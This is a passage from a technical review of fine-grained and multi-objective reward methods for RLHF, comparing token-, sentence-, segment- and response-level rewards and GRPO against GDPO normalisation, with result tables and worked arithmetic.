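| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 9.73% | 12.58 ± 0.85% | 2.83% | 5.10 ± 0.48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 21.61% | 27.08 ± 1.25% | 8.41% | 9.35 ± 0.63% |

DATC had the higher average in every case and used 6% to 9% more GPU time. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, however, the gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

On the Qwen base model, the researchers also shuffled the weights within each response, so the same weights fell on random tokens. The AlpacaEval win rate dropped to 32.62%, below plain GRPO, so the gain depended on which tokens got the large weights. In the same test, RED reached only 13.21%, although under PPO it had beaten a single reward at the end of the response. One possible reason is that GRPO has no value model to correct misleading scores for unfinished text.

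### Dividing two scores at once

Of these methods, only RED includes two competing reward models in its main experiments. The researchers used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. They computed prefix differences for each reward model and trained on half the helpfulness reward minus half the harm score. Taking differences is linear, so weighting the two scores before or after splitting them across tokens gives the same token rewards. The best policy for a given pair of weights should therefore be the same as without RED.

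The table shows the average scores with a single reward at the end of each response and with RED. RLOO, an algorithm without a value model, compares each response with the others to the same prompt.

| Model and algorithm | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Harm (lower is better) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, PPO | 1.68 → 1.71 | 0.67 → 0.41 | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| LLaMA3-8B, PPO | 14.87 → 14.24 | −0.45 → −0.77 | 7.66 → 7.50 |
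| LLaMA-7B, RLOO | 1.33 → 2.27 | 0.85 → 2.05 | 0.24 → 0.11 |

With the same weights, RED made LLaMA3 safer but less helpful, while under RLOO it made LLaMA more helpful but much more harmful. The combined score fell slightly in both cases. Some of this may be variation between runs, but the weights evidently didn't determine the balance between helpfulness and safety by themselves. In a second set of PPO runs, which adjusted the weight on harm during training, RED improved the average helpfulness and harm scores for both models.

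## Whole response, sentence, segment or token: two direct comparisons

Zhong and colleagues got better results from token rewards than from the same rewards added up at the end of each sentence. Chen and colleagues argue for starting with sentences. Two studies from 2025 compare the granularities more directly. In one, sentence rewards work better than both token and whole-response rewards. In the other, short segments work best, and sentence-like units do slightly worse than whole responses once the scores are corrected for length.

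Both studies use a single reward for overall preference, learned from people's choices between whole responses, so they have no weights to set between objectives. They also avoid the problem with Fine-Grained RLHF's question-answering test, where the granularity changed along with the number and type of rewards.

### A reward model that scores sentences

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, chose the sentence as a compromise between the whole response and the single token, which carries too little meaning for a reward model to judge. Their reward model works like this:

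1. A program splits the response $y$ into sentences.
2. The reward model gives a score $R_i$ to the text up to the end of sentence $i$. The score of the prompt alone is $R_0$.
3. The reward for a sentence is the difference between the scores at its end and at its start, $r_i = R_i - R_{i-1}$.
4. An attention mechanism, a trained component that decides how much each part of a text should count, gives each sentence a weight $w_i$. The score of the whole response is $e(x,y) = \sum_i w_i r_i$.
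5. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss on these whole-response scores.

RED also uses differences between scores, but it takes them from a finished reward model that learned only from complete responses. Qiu and colleagues instead use the differences when training the reward model.

The weights are essential to this. Suppose the prompt scores 0 and the text scores 0.2, 1.0 and 0.8 after its first, second and third sentences. The sentence rewards are 0.2, 0.8 and −0.2. If every weight equals the same number $c$, the intermediate scores cancel, as they do in RED, and only $c\,(R_n - R_0)$ remains, which is 0.8 here for $c = 1$. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $R_0$ cancels as well when $c$ is the same for both. Only the final scores are left in the loss, and the result is an ordinary response-level reward model. Its scores after the first and second sentences could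 be anything, which is the problem that Rashid and colleagues identified for reward models trained on complete texts. (If $c$ is instead one divided by the number of sentences, the responses' lengths enter the comparison too, but the intermediate scores still drop out.)

Unequal weights bring the intermediate scores back. Rearranging the weighted sum gives

$$e(x,y) = w_n R_n - w_1 R_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (w_i - w_{i+1})\,R_i .$$

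With weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 in the example, the response scores 0.58 instead of 0.8, and the score after the second sentence is multiplied by 0.6. The formula also shows that human comparisons constrain the score after sentence $i$ only to the extent that the sentence's weight differs from the next one's. This limits the method when neighbouring sentences have nearly equal weights, because the comparisons then barely constrain the score between them.

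### Sentence-level training against its rivals

RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The sentence-level model scored 2.7 points higher on it than the response-level model. The benchmark only tests judgments of complete responses, so this result doesn't show whether the sentence-level model divides credit correctly among sentences.

To compare the policies, Qiu and colleagues used AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the policy trained with sentence-level rewards, as reported in the June 2025 revision of their paper.

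| Opponent | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with response-level rewards | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Policy trained with token-level rewards | 53.4% | 62.8% |

On 805 prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by about 3.4 points in either direction, so the 58.5% is a real lead. But it falls to about 50% after length control, which estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. Most of the advantage over response-level training seems to have come with longer answers.

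Against token-level training, the length correction has the opposite effect, raising sentence-level training's win rate by more than nine points. The correction raises a win rate when the opponent writes longer answers, so the token-level policy was probably the wordiest of the three. The case for sentence-level over token-level rewards is therefore fairly strong at equal length but marginal without the correction. The case for sentence-level over whole-response rewards is instead weaker after the correction.

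### Learning rewards for tokens from whole-text rankings

The other comparison grew out of earlier work on token-level rewards. In *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used only rankings of complete texts to train a network that gives each token a score between 0 and 1. They combined the token scores of each text into one number and adjusted the network until these numbers reproduced the ranking. When there are two texts and the token scores are added, the training loss is again the Bradley–Terry loss.

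Adding up positive scores favours longer texts, as with Fine-Grained RLHF's factuality reward, so Yang and colleagues considered three alternatives: the average, a soft maximum that mostly reflects the best token, and a soft minimum that mostly reflects the worst. The right choice depends on the task. For example, the soft maximum suits a model that writes short prompts to steer a text classifier, because one key token can matter more than several passable ones.

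They also kept retraining the reward network during the first half of policy training, because the policy's output gradually moves away from the kind of text the network was trained on. Retraining it throughout would have taken more computation without improving the results much. Their experiments, on prompt writing and summarisation, used much simpler policy updates than PPO.

### Cutting a response where the next token is hard to predict

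In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to PPO and larger models. Shentao Yang, the first author of the 2023 paper, is a joint lead author. The team had come to think that tokens are too small to score individually. Llama 3.1's vocabulary includes fragments such as "Brit" and "redd", whose contribution depends on the letters that follow, and a left-to-right reward model has to score them before it processes those letters.

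Their segments come from the fine-tuned model that serves as the starting point for training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Its uncertainty about the next token is the entropy of its predictions:

$$H_t = -\sum_{a} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s_t)\,\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s_t).$$

When $H_t$ exceeds a cutoff, set at 1.75 in the main experiment, token $t$ starts a new segment. For example, after "the Four Noble", a model writing about Buddhism might give "Truths" a probability of 0.97 and one alternative 0.03. The entropy is then only 0.13 with natural logarithms, so "Truths" stays in the same segment. If ten tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2.30 and a new segment begins. This rule assumes that words inside a unit of meaning are easier to predict than the word that opens the next unit.

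In tests of four cutoffs, 1.5 produced a weaker policy than 1.75 or above. Yin and colleagues report that segments average 10 to 22 tokens for cutoffs from 1.75 to 2.25, which they equate with about 3 to 7 words. But English text usually has about three words for every four tokens, so 10 to 22 tokens would be about 7 to 16 words. The segments may therefore be closer in length to a clause than to a short phrase.

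To train the reward model, they averaged the segment rewards of each response and applied the Bradley–Terry loss to the averages. Suppose the preferred response has three segments with rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and the other has two with rewards of 0.3 and 0.1. The averages are 0.5 and 0.2, so the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.57. Rewards of 0.5 for all three segments of the preferred response would fit this comparison equally well. The reward model therefore has to use patterns across many comparisons to learn which segments deserve credit. Its training data, the preference-700K collection, combine several public datasets for that purpose.

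In one example from PPO training, the policy answered a question about earthquakes by repeating the same sentence about tectonic plates. The segment-level reward model gave the repetitions low rewards throughout, while a token-level model gave high rewards to some of their tokens. In another example, the token-level model rewarded only some letters of "Truths". Both examples are hand-picked, but they fit the argument about fragments.

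### Adjusting segment rewards for their position

PPO implementations usually subtract the average reward and divide by the standard deviation before training. Yin and colleagues found that this worked badly with segment rewards. Responses often open with a polite phrase that has little content and earns a low reward. Subtracting the average segment reward makes that low reward clearly negative, so the policy learns to leave out openings that a good answer needs.

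They instead estimated the average and the standard deviation separately for each position. For a segment a fraction $p$ of the way through the response, counted in segments, two regressions give

$$\mathrm{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \mathrm{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma ,$$

and the normalised reward is $(r - \mathrm{Mean}(p))/\mathrm{Std}(p)$. With invented values of $w_\mu = 0.2$, $b_\mu = 0.6$ and a constant standard deviation of 0.5, the expected reward at $p = 0.1$ is 0.14. An opening phrase with a reward of 0.2 then gets +0.12. Measured against an overall average of 0.4, it would get −0.40.

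This normalisation also addresses a mismatch between the reward model, which is trained on averages, and PPO, which maximises the sum of the segment rewards and so can favour longer answers. After normalisation, an ordinary segment gets a reward of about zero wherever it appears. As a side effect, the same opening phrase gets a different reward in a longer response. If it is the second of 20 segments, it is at $p = 0.1$, but if it is the second of four, it is at $p = 0.5$, where its reward would be −0.52 using the invented numbers.

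Finally, the algorithm divides each segment's reward evenly among its tokens. In a four-token segment with a reward of 0.12, each token receives 0.03. Every token then receives a reward, as with token-level rewards, but all tokens in a segment receive the same amount.

Both steps mattered a great deal. The table shows policies trained from Phi3-mini Instruct, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure win rates against fixed reference answers, and the third column gives the length of the AlpacaEval 2 answers in characters.

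| Variant of the segment method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31.05% | 2,257 | 34.0% |
| No normalisation | 19.64% | 2,446 | 29.9% |
| One average for all segments | 17.34% | 2,420 | 31.3% |
| Average of final segments only | 20.30% | 2,551 | 29.2% |
| Reward on the segment's last token | 25.98% | 2,666 | 39.1% |
| Full segment reward on every token | 26.34% | 1,795 | 23.0% |

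When each segment's reward was placed on its last token instead of being divided evenly among its tokens, answers became 18% longer and the Arena-Hard score rose by five points, although both methods give the segment the same total reward. Yin and colleagues explain the extra length by saying that zeros on the other tokens dilute strongly negative rewards. Because the totals are equal, this dilution can only have an effect through how PPO assigns credit over time. Repeating the full reward on every token changes the total, because the reward for a ten-token segment is then counted ten times.

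### PPO at four granularities

For the main comparison, Yin and colleagues trained a reward model for each granularity and then a policy on each reward model. The token-level and response-level reward models use the same code as the segment-level one, but with different entropy cutoffs. A cutoff of 0 makes every token start a segment, while with a cutoff of 1,000 only the end of the response receives a score. This keeps the data and the training procedure nearly constant.

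Their program splits the text into "sentences" at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, but also at commas, colons, semicolons and line breaks. Wu and colleagues would call most of the resulting pieces sub-sentences. In the table, "punctuation" stands for this version. The last two rows show hybrid tests, in which a reward model is trained at one granularity and used at another.

| Unit of the reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Characters | Arena-Hard | Tokens | MT-Bench |
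|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini before training | 18.89% | 14.41% | 1,473 | 25.1% | 490 | 7.33 |
| Response | 27.05% | 29.07% | 2,164 | 31.3% | 623 | 7.46 |
| Punctuation | 25.56% | 32.92% | 2,626 | 32.8% | 671 | 7.51 |
| Token | 27.82% | 26.46% | 1,940 | 27.2% | 533 | 7.58 |
| Segment | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 593 | 7.65 |
| Response-level model, used on segments | 14.39% | 6.46% | 691 | 11.1% | 308 | 6.61 |
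| Segment-level model, used on whole responses | 27.15% | 28.20% | 2,079 | 30.9% | 620 | 7.38 |

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn conversations that a judge model scores from 1 to 10. The character counts come from AlpacaEval 2 and the token counts from Arena-Hard.

Segments did best on every measure, and their answers were not the longest. But the individual differences are often small. A win rate near 30% has a margin of error of about three points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and about four on Arena-Hard's 500, and Yin and colleagues give only one figure per setting, without reporting how much results vary between runs. Rewards for pieces split at punctuation beat response-level rewards by almost four points in the raw AlpacaEval figures, with answers 21% longer, but fell one and a half points behind after the correction for length.

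Tests on other models make the advantage of segments more convincing. The table below combines the results of those tests with results that Yang and colleagues added to their 2023 paper in January 2025. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, and all figures are percentages.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, response | AlpacaEval 2, token | AlpacaEval 2, segment | Arena-Hard, response | Arena-Hard, token | Arena-Hard, segment |
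|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini Instruct (3.8B) | 27.05 | 27.82 | 31.05 | 31.3 | 27.2 | 34.0 |
| Phi3.1-mini, fine-tuned only (3.8B) | 19.39 | 22.48 | 26.19 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3, fine-tuned only (8B) | 21.20 | 23.84 | 25.11 | 18.7 | 26.0 | 30.4 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct (8B) | 40.77 | 45.81 | – | 36.6 | 49.3 | – |

The last row comes from the January 2025 update, which presents it as part of the same experiments and refers readers to Yin and colleagues for details. The update's Llama-3 figures for responses and tokens are identical to those in the 2025 paper, so the update is not an independent replication. The Llama-3.1 pair doesn't appear in the January 2025 text of the segment paper and has no corresponding segment result.

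Token rewards beat response-level rewards on all four models in AlpacaEval 2 and on three of the four in Arena-Hard. The exception is Phi3-mini Instruct, where they lost by four points. Prior preference training alone does not explain this loss. Both Instruct models had been through it, unlike the two fine-tuned models, yet token rewards gained almost 13 points on Llama-3.1 Instruct.

Length may explain part of the pattern, because these Arena-Hard figures have no length correction. The policy trained on token rewards scored lower than the one trained on response-level rewards on Phi3-mini, where its answers were 14% shorter, and higher on Llama-3, where they were 21% longer. On Phi3.1-mini, the two policies wrote answers of nearly the same length and the token-reward policy still scored 3.7 points higher, so length can't be the whole explanation.

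The Phi3-mini policies were also tested on standard benchmarks that don't depend on a judge's preferences. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved 81.6% before training. This fell to 77.8% with response-level rewards, but rose to 84.1% with punctuation pieces, 86.7% with segments and 87.3% with tokens. Applying the segment-level reward model to whole responses also lowered it, to 78.6%. The finer rewards therefore did better on GSM8K whether or not their units were meaningful, although the policies were not trained for mathematics and their averages over six tests differed by less than one point.

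### Using a reward model at the wrong granularity

The clearest warning in either study comes from the hybrid rows of the main table, where Yin and colleagues used a response-level reward model to score segments. The trained policy was worse than the model it started from. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate fell from 14.41% to 6.46%, and its answers shrank to less than half their former length.

Qiu and colleagues found the same weakness with sentences. They trained one policy using a response-level reward model to score single sentences, and the policy trained with their sentence-level model beat it in 76.5% of comparisons. This gap is far larger than the gaps between policies whose reward models were trained for the level of text they scored.

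A likely reason for the short answers is that a response-level model has only had to score finished text. If it gives a low score to anything that stops halfway, the policy is penalized for every segment before the last, and it can reduce the total penalty by writing fewer segments.

Yet RED applies an ordinary response-level model at every token, and under PPO it still beat a single reward at the end. The difference is probably that RED uses changes in the score, so strange intermediate values don't affect the total. If a developer instead adds up the plain scores at the ends of segments, every strange value stays in the total and changes which response is best.

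The reverse mismatch was nearly harmless. When Yin and colleagues averaged the segment-level model's rewards and gave the average at the end of the response, the policy performed about as well as one trained with ordinary response-level rewards, so the segment-level model was no better at judging whole responses. Giving its rewards segment by segment instead raised scores by 3.9 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 3.1 on Arena-Hard.

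That is similar evidence to RTO's test with all rewards on the last token, but it isolates the effect of timing less well. RTO's variants had the same total reward, whereas here one policy maximises an average and the other a sum of rewards adjusted for position, so the objective changed along with the timing. By contrast, Qiu and colleagues' finer reward model did judge whole responses better on RewardBench. Both findings can hold, because accuracy on a benchmark of response pairs doesn't guarantee a better policy.

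### Why the rankings differ

| Experiment and measure | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, AlpacaEval | sentence ahead of token and of response |
| Yin and colleagues, Phi3-mini, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | segment, token, response, punctuation |
| Yin and colleagues, Phi3-mini, AlpacaEval 2, raw | segment, punctuation, response, token |
| Yin and colleagues, Phi3-mini, Arena-Hard | segment, punctuation, response, token |
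| Yin and colleagues, Phi3-mini, MT-Bench | segment, token, punctuation, response |
| Zhong and colleagues, Llama-3, both benchmarks | token, sentence, response |

The two papers disagree partly because they define "sentence" differently. Yin and colleagues' "sentence" is often only a clause, so its weak result is little evidence against sentence-level rewards as Qiu and colleagues define them. Pieces cut at every comma may also be no longer than segments that average ten tokens or more, which casts doubt on the explanation that segments do better because they are smaller than sentences. The difference may instead come from where the cuts fall, or from how well each version's rewards suited PPO.

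The studies also disagree about whether token-level or response-level rewards work better. Qiu and colleagues compare each with sentence-level rewards, and the Bradley–Terry formula can convert their figures into a direct comparison if the judge's preferences are consistent. By this estimate, response-level training would beat token-level training about 61% of the time at equal length, but only about 45% of the time without the length correction. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, token-level rewards do better at equal length on every model. Judges aren't perfectly consistent, so 61% is a rough figure, but its disagreement with Yin and colleagues' results is hard to explain by chance alone.

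The most likely source of this conflict is the token baseline, because "token-level" covers very different rewards. Yin and colleagues fitted token scores through an average over the response, and the January 2025 update credits new techniques with making such rewards work in PPO with large models. Zhong and colleagues took their token scores from a DPO model. Researchers also have more reason to refine their own method than the ones they compare it with. A badly scaled token reward would lose to almost any alternative, even if tokens are a good unit for rewards.

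The token-level policy seems to have written the longest answers in Qiu and colleagues' test, but on Phi3-mini it wrote the shortest of the four. A difference reward gives nothing to a sentence that leaves the score unchanged, whereas a sum of separate segment rewards needs normalisation to do the same. Such details can change how much a policy writes, whatever the unit of reward.

The results also depend on what each policy is compared with. Qiu and colleagues report how often one trained policy beats another, while Yin and colleagues report how often each policy beats fixed reference answers, with GPT-4 models as judges. A policy that does very well on a few prompts can beat strong reference answers more often than a more consistent policy does, yet lose to that policy in most direct comparisons.

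The learning algorithm is another possible cause. RED's contrasting results under PPO and GRPO suggest that a ranking found with one may not hold for the other. The effect of model size is harder to assess because the 8-billion-parameter model came from a different family than the 3.8-billion one. The segment method helped at both sizes, and its lead over token rewards on AlpacaEval 2 was smallest on the larger model.

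In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the choice of normalisation changed the length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 11 to 14 points, whereas the four granularities differed by at most 5.5. A developer who had tried segments with the standard normalisation would have concluded that they were much worse than whole responses. Choosing a normalisation is even harder with several rewards, because each reward has its own average and spread at each position, and dividing by that spread changes each objective's effective weight.

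## GDPO and Pareto-Lenient Consensus: combining rewards in one policy update

A developer with several rewards can add them and then normalise the total, or normalise each one and then add. Developers who use GRPO have mostly added first. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, for example, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. One reward model scored all four between 0 and 1, and GRPO normalised the unweighted total. All four scores improved, although the same reward model provided both the training rewards and the evaluation scores. Adding first can evidently work when the rewards share a scale.

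### What GRPO loses when it normalises a sum

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, show how adding first can discard information. Suppose two verifiers each give a reward of 0 or 1, and the model writes two responses per prompt. On one prompt the responses have totals of 0 and 1, and on another they have 0 and 2. GRPO's normalisation gives both pairs advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. Passing both checks when the other response passes neither earns no more reinforcement than passing one. Liu and colleagues call this reward collapse. (Their figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by the number of responses minus one. The version in the earlier GRPO examples would give −1 and +1 for both pairs.)

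Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward before adding them together. If two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, they differ on only one reward, so their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. The other reward contributes nothing because both responses score the same on it. If the totals are 0 and 2, the responses differ on both rewards, and the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41.

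Responses to the same prompt can also collapse. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to any two responses in a group with the same weighted total, whichever rewards they earned. This is less obviously a fault, since a developer who sets equal weights has declared the two rewards equally valuable. When GDPO separates such responses, it does so by how rare each success was, as in this invented group:

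| Response | Accuracy | Format | GRPO advantage | GDPO, sum of normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Only one response was accurate, but two had the right format, so GDPO reinforces accuracy more.

GDPO can't always distinguish between responses whose rewards add up to the same total. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses with rewards of 1, 1, 0 from one verifier and 0, 0, 1 from the other, and write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. Each reward does produce them on its own, but the second reward is always 1 minus the first, so with equal weights the normalised values cancel and every advantage is zero, as under GRPO.

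### GDPO's three steps

Let $r_k^{(i,j)}$ be reward $k$ for response $j$ to prompt $i$.

1. GDPO normalises each reward within the group of responses to one prompt:

$$A_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{r_k^{(i,j)} - \mathrm{mean}_j\big(r_k^{(i,j)}\big)}{\mathrm{std}_j\big(r_k^{(i,j)}\big)} .$$

2. It adds the results, with the developer's weights:

$$A_{\mathrm{sum}}^{(i,j)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, A_k^{(i,j)} .$$

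3. It normalises these sums over all responses in the batch, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

The last step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Without it, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge. The rest of the algorithm is the same as GRPO, so every token of a response still gets the same advantage. A later method, MRTPO, however, distributes GDPO's advantages over tokens.

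### What a weight means before and after normalisation

Suppose a reward model gives good answers 10 points for quality and bad answers 0, while a verifier gives short answers 1 point and long answers 0. The table shows the advantages for four answers when both weights are 0.5 and when the weight on brevity is 1. The GDPO figures omit the batch step, which rescales all of them together.

| Answer | GRPO, equal weights | GDPO, equal weights | GRPO, brevity doubled | GDPO, brevity doubled |
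|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, short | +1.09 | +1.0 | +1.18 | +1.5 |
| good, long | +0.90 | 0 | +0.78 | −0.5 |
| bad, short | −0.90 | 0 | −0.78 | +0.5 |
| bad, long | −1.09 | −1.0 | −1.18 | −1.5 |

With GRPO and equal weights, a good answer gains 2.0 over a bad one, but a short answer gains only 0.2 over a long one. This ten-to-one ratio comes entirely from the rewards' standard deviations, which are 5 for quality and 0.5 for brevity. Doubling the weight on brevity reduces the ratio to five to one. With GDPO, equal weights give the rewards equal influence, and doubling one weight makes that reward count twice as much.

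*Two is better than one* (2026) describes the same implicit reweighting and tests it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, changing only how the advantage is constructed. Accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were normalised separately, but peaked early and drifted down with the plain sum.

Adding rewards before normalizing them causes another problem when they conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that opposing rewards can push the standard deviation of their sum towards zero, which amplifies noise. If one response earns rewards of 1 and 0 and another earns 0 and 0.98, their totals differ by only 0.02, yet GRPO gives them full-sized opposite advantages, while GDPO gives both an advantage of zero.

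GDPO's weights have their own drawback. They apply to rewards measured in standard deviations within a group, and the size of a standard deviation varies from prompt to prompt. If 15 of 16 answers are short enough, the one long answer gets −3.87 for length and the others get +0.26. If half are short enough, the long answers get −1 and the short ones +1. With a length reward that changes gradually, a five-token difference on one prompt can count as much as a 500-token difference on another. GDPO's weights therefore set how much each reward influences training, but not a fixed exchange rate between, say, accuracy and tokens saved.

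### Tool calling: a gain, and a failed alternative

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call external tools such as a weather service. A format reward of 0 or 1 checked the structure of the output, and a correctness reward from −3 to 3 measured how well the calls matched the correct ones. The two rewards had equal weight. The table gives averages over five runs on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

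| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, and GDPO added 2.6 points of accuracy on the smaller model and 1.7 on the larger.

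The model trained with the variant that only subtracts the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, never produced the required format. This variant seems to be a simpler way to prevent reward collapse, because totals of 0 and 1 give −0.5 and 0.5, while 0 and 2 give −1 and 1. Some developers already leave out the division for other reasons. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability, but the rewards' different ranges may also have contributed. When all responses to a prompt are equally correct, ordinary GRPO scales up the remaining differences in format to full size, while this variant leaves them small compared with the correctness differences on other prompts.

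*SAW* repeats the comparison of GRPO and GDPO with the same task and models, using version 4 of the leaderboard. GDPO scored higher than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.82% to 32.55%) but lower on the 3-billion-parameter one (35.58% to 36.27%). GDPO's advantage on this task is therefore small enough to depend on the test or the training run.

### Mathematics: shorter answers, at a price

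In the mathematics experiment, one reward was 1 for a correct final answer and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models with 16 responses per prompt. The evaluation included AIME, a set of hard competition problems, and allowed responses of up to 32,000 tokens so that long answers could still count as correct.

| Model, on AIME | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Over 4,000 tokens: untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
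|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Training with either GDPO or GRPO shortened the models' responses but made every model less accurate on AIME. Accuracy fell less with GDPO. The 7-billion-parameter model, for example, lost 2.3 points with GDPO and 5.2 with GRPO.

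Across three models and five tests, GDPO produced fewer answers over the length limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. Liu and colleagues' claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO holds for length, but it holds for accuracy mainly with the smallest model and on AIME.

The training curves show that, with both methods, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, and it recovered more with GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness began to fall again with GRPO and the longest responses grew sharply, while with GDPO correctness kept rising and the longest responses kept getting shorter.

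### Code: two rewards, then three

For code, the rewards were the share of tests passed, a length reward available only to programs that passed every test, and, in some runs, a reward for executing without errors. The table averages Liu and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1-7B over four benchmarks.

| Method | Tests passed | Over 4,000 tokens | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
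| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO led in tests passed. When an error reward was added, the methods passed equally many tests, and GDPO led in the other two qualities. The added reward cut GDPO's faulty programs by about a third but lowered the share of tests it passed by 1.4 points.

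### Lowering the weight on length

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a developer could prioritize correctness by adjusting the reward weights. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with both GRPO and GDPO, keeping the correctness weight at 1 and setting the length weight to 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.

Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many AIME answers exceeded the limit. The rate moved by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 with GDPO. Going from 0.75 to 0.5 didn't consistently raise it. The rate rose clearly only at 0.25, on AIME for both methods and on the easier MATH set for GDPO alone.

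Their explanation is that length is much easier to learn than correctness, so the model maximises it first at almost any weight. GRPO's normalisation may add to the effect. Suppose every answer to a hard problem is wrong and half of the answers are short. The totals are then $w$ and 0, which GRPO turns into +1 and −1 whatever the weight $w$ is. With GDPO the values are $+w$ and $-w$ before the batch step, so lowering the weight still has an effect, which fits its slightly larger response in the experiment. (The runs used dynamic sampling, which drops uninformative prompts. If it dropped all prompts without a correct answer, this explanation doesn't apply to them, though it still would to a developer who trains without the filter.)

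The remedy was to change the reward itself. A conditioned reward pays for one quality only when another has reached a threshold. Here, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct:

| Answer | Ordinary rewards | Conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|
| correct, short | $1 + w$ | $1 + w$ |
| correct, long | 1 | 1 |
| wrong, short | $w$ | 0 |
| wrong, long | 0 | 0 |

A model can no longer get any reward by giving up quickly. Correctness now dips only slightly early in training. The next table compares the ordinary and conditioned rewards at a length weight of 1.0. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers over 4,000 tokens.

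| Test | Untrained | GRPO, ordinary | GDPO, ordinary | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6%, 26.0% | 94.1%, 0.5% | 93.9%, 0.1% | 93.2%, 2.7% | 93.9%, 1.4% |
| AIME | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| AMC | 82.9%, 67.5% | 83.8%, 0.6% | 84.0%, 0.3% | 82.9%, 8.6% | 85.9%, 3.8% |
| Minerva | 49.8%, 41.8% | 53.2%, 0.2% | 53.8%, 0.1% | 53.2%, 2.5% | 53.4%, 1.0% |
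| Olympiad | 58.2%, 60.6% | 60.2%, 1.1% | 59.7%, 0.4% | 59.1%, 10.3% | 60.8%, 6.2% |

With GDPO and the conditioned reward, the model was 2.3 points more accurate on AIME than before training, and only one answer in eight exceeded the length limit. With GRPO, more answers exceeded the limit and accuracy was lower.

The effects of the weights also became more predictable. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the conditioned reward from 1.0 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers rose steadily on both AIME and MATH, with both methods. The rise need not be proportional to the change in weight, so a developer would still need trial runs to find the weight for a given rate. Because only correct answers can earn the length reward, conditioning also raises the effective weight on correctness. That can't fully explain the gain, because Liu and colleagues report that conditioning improved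 the prioritised objective more than changing the weights alone did.

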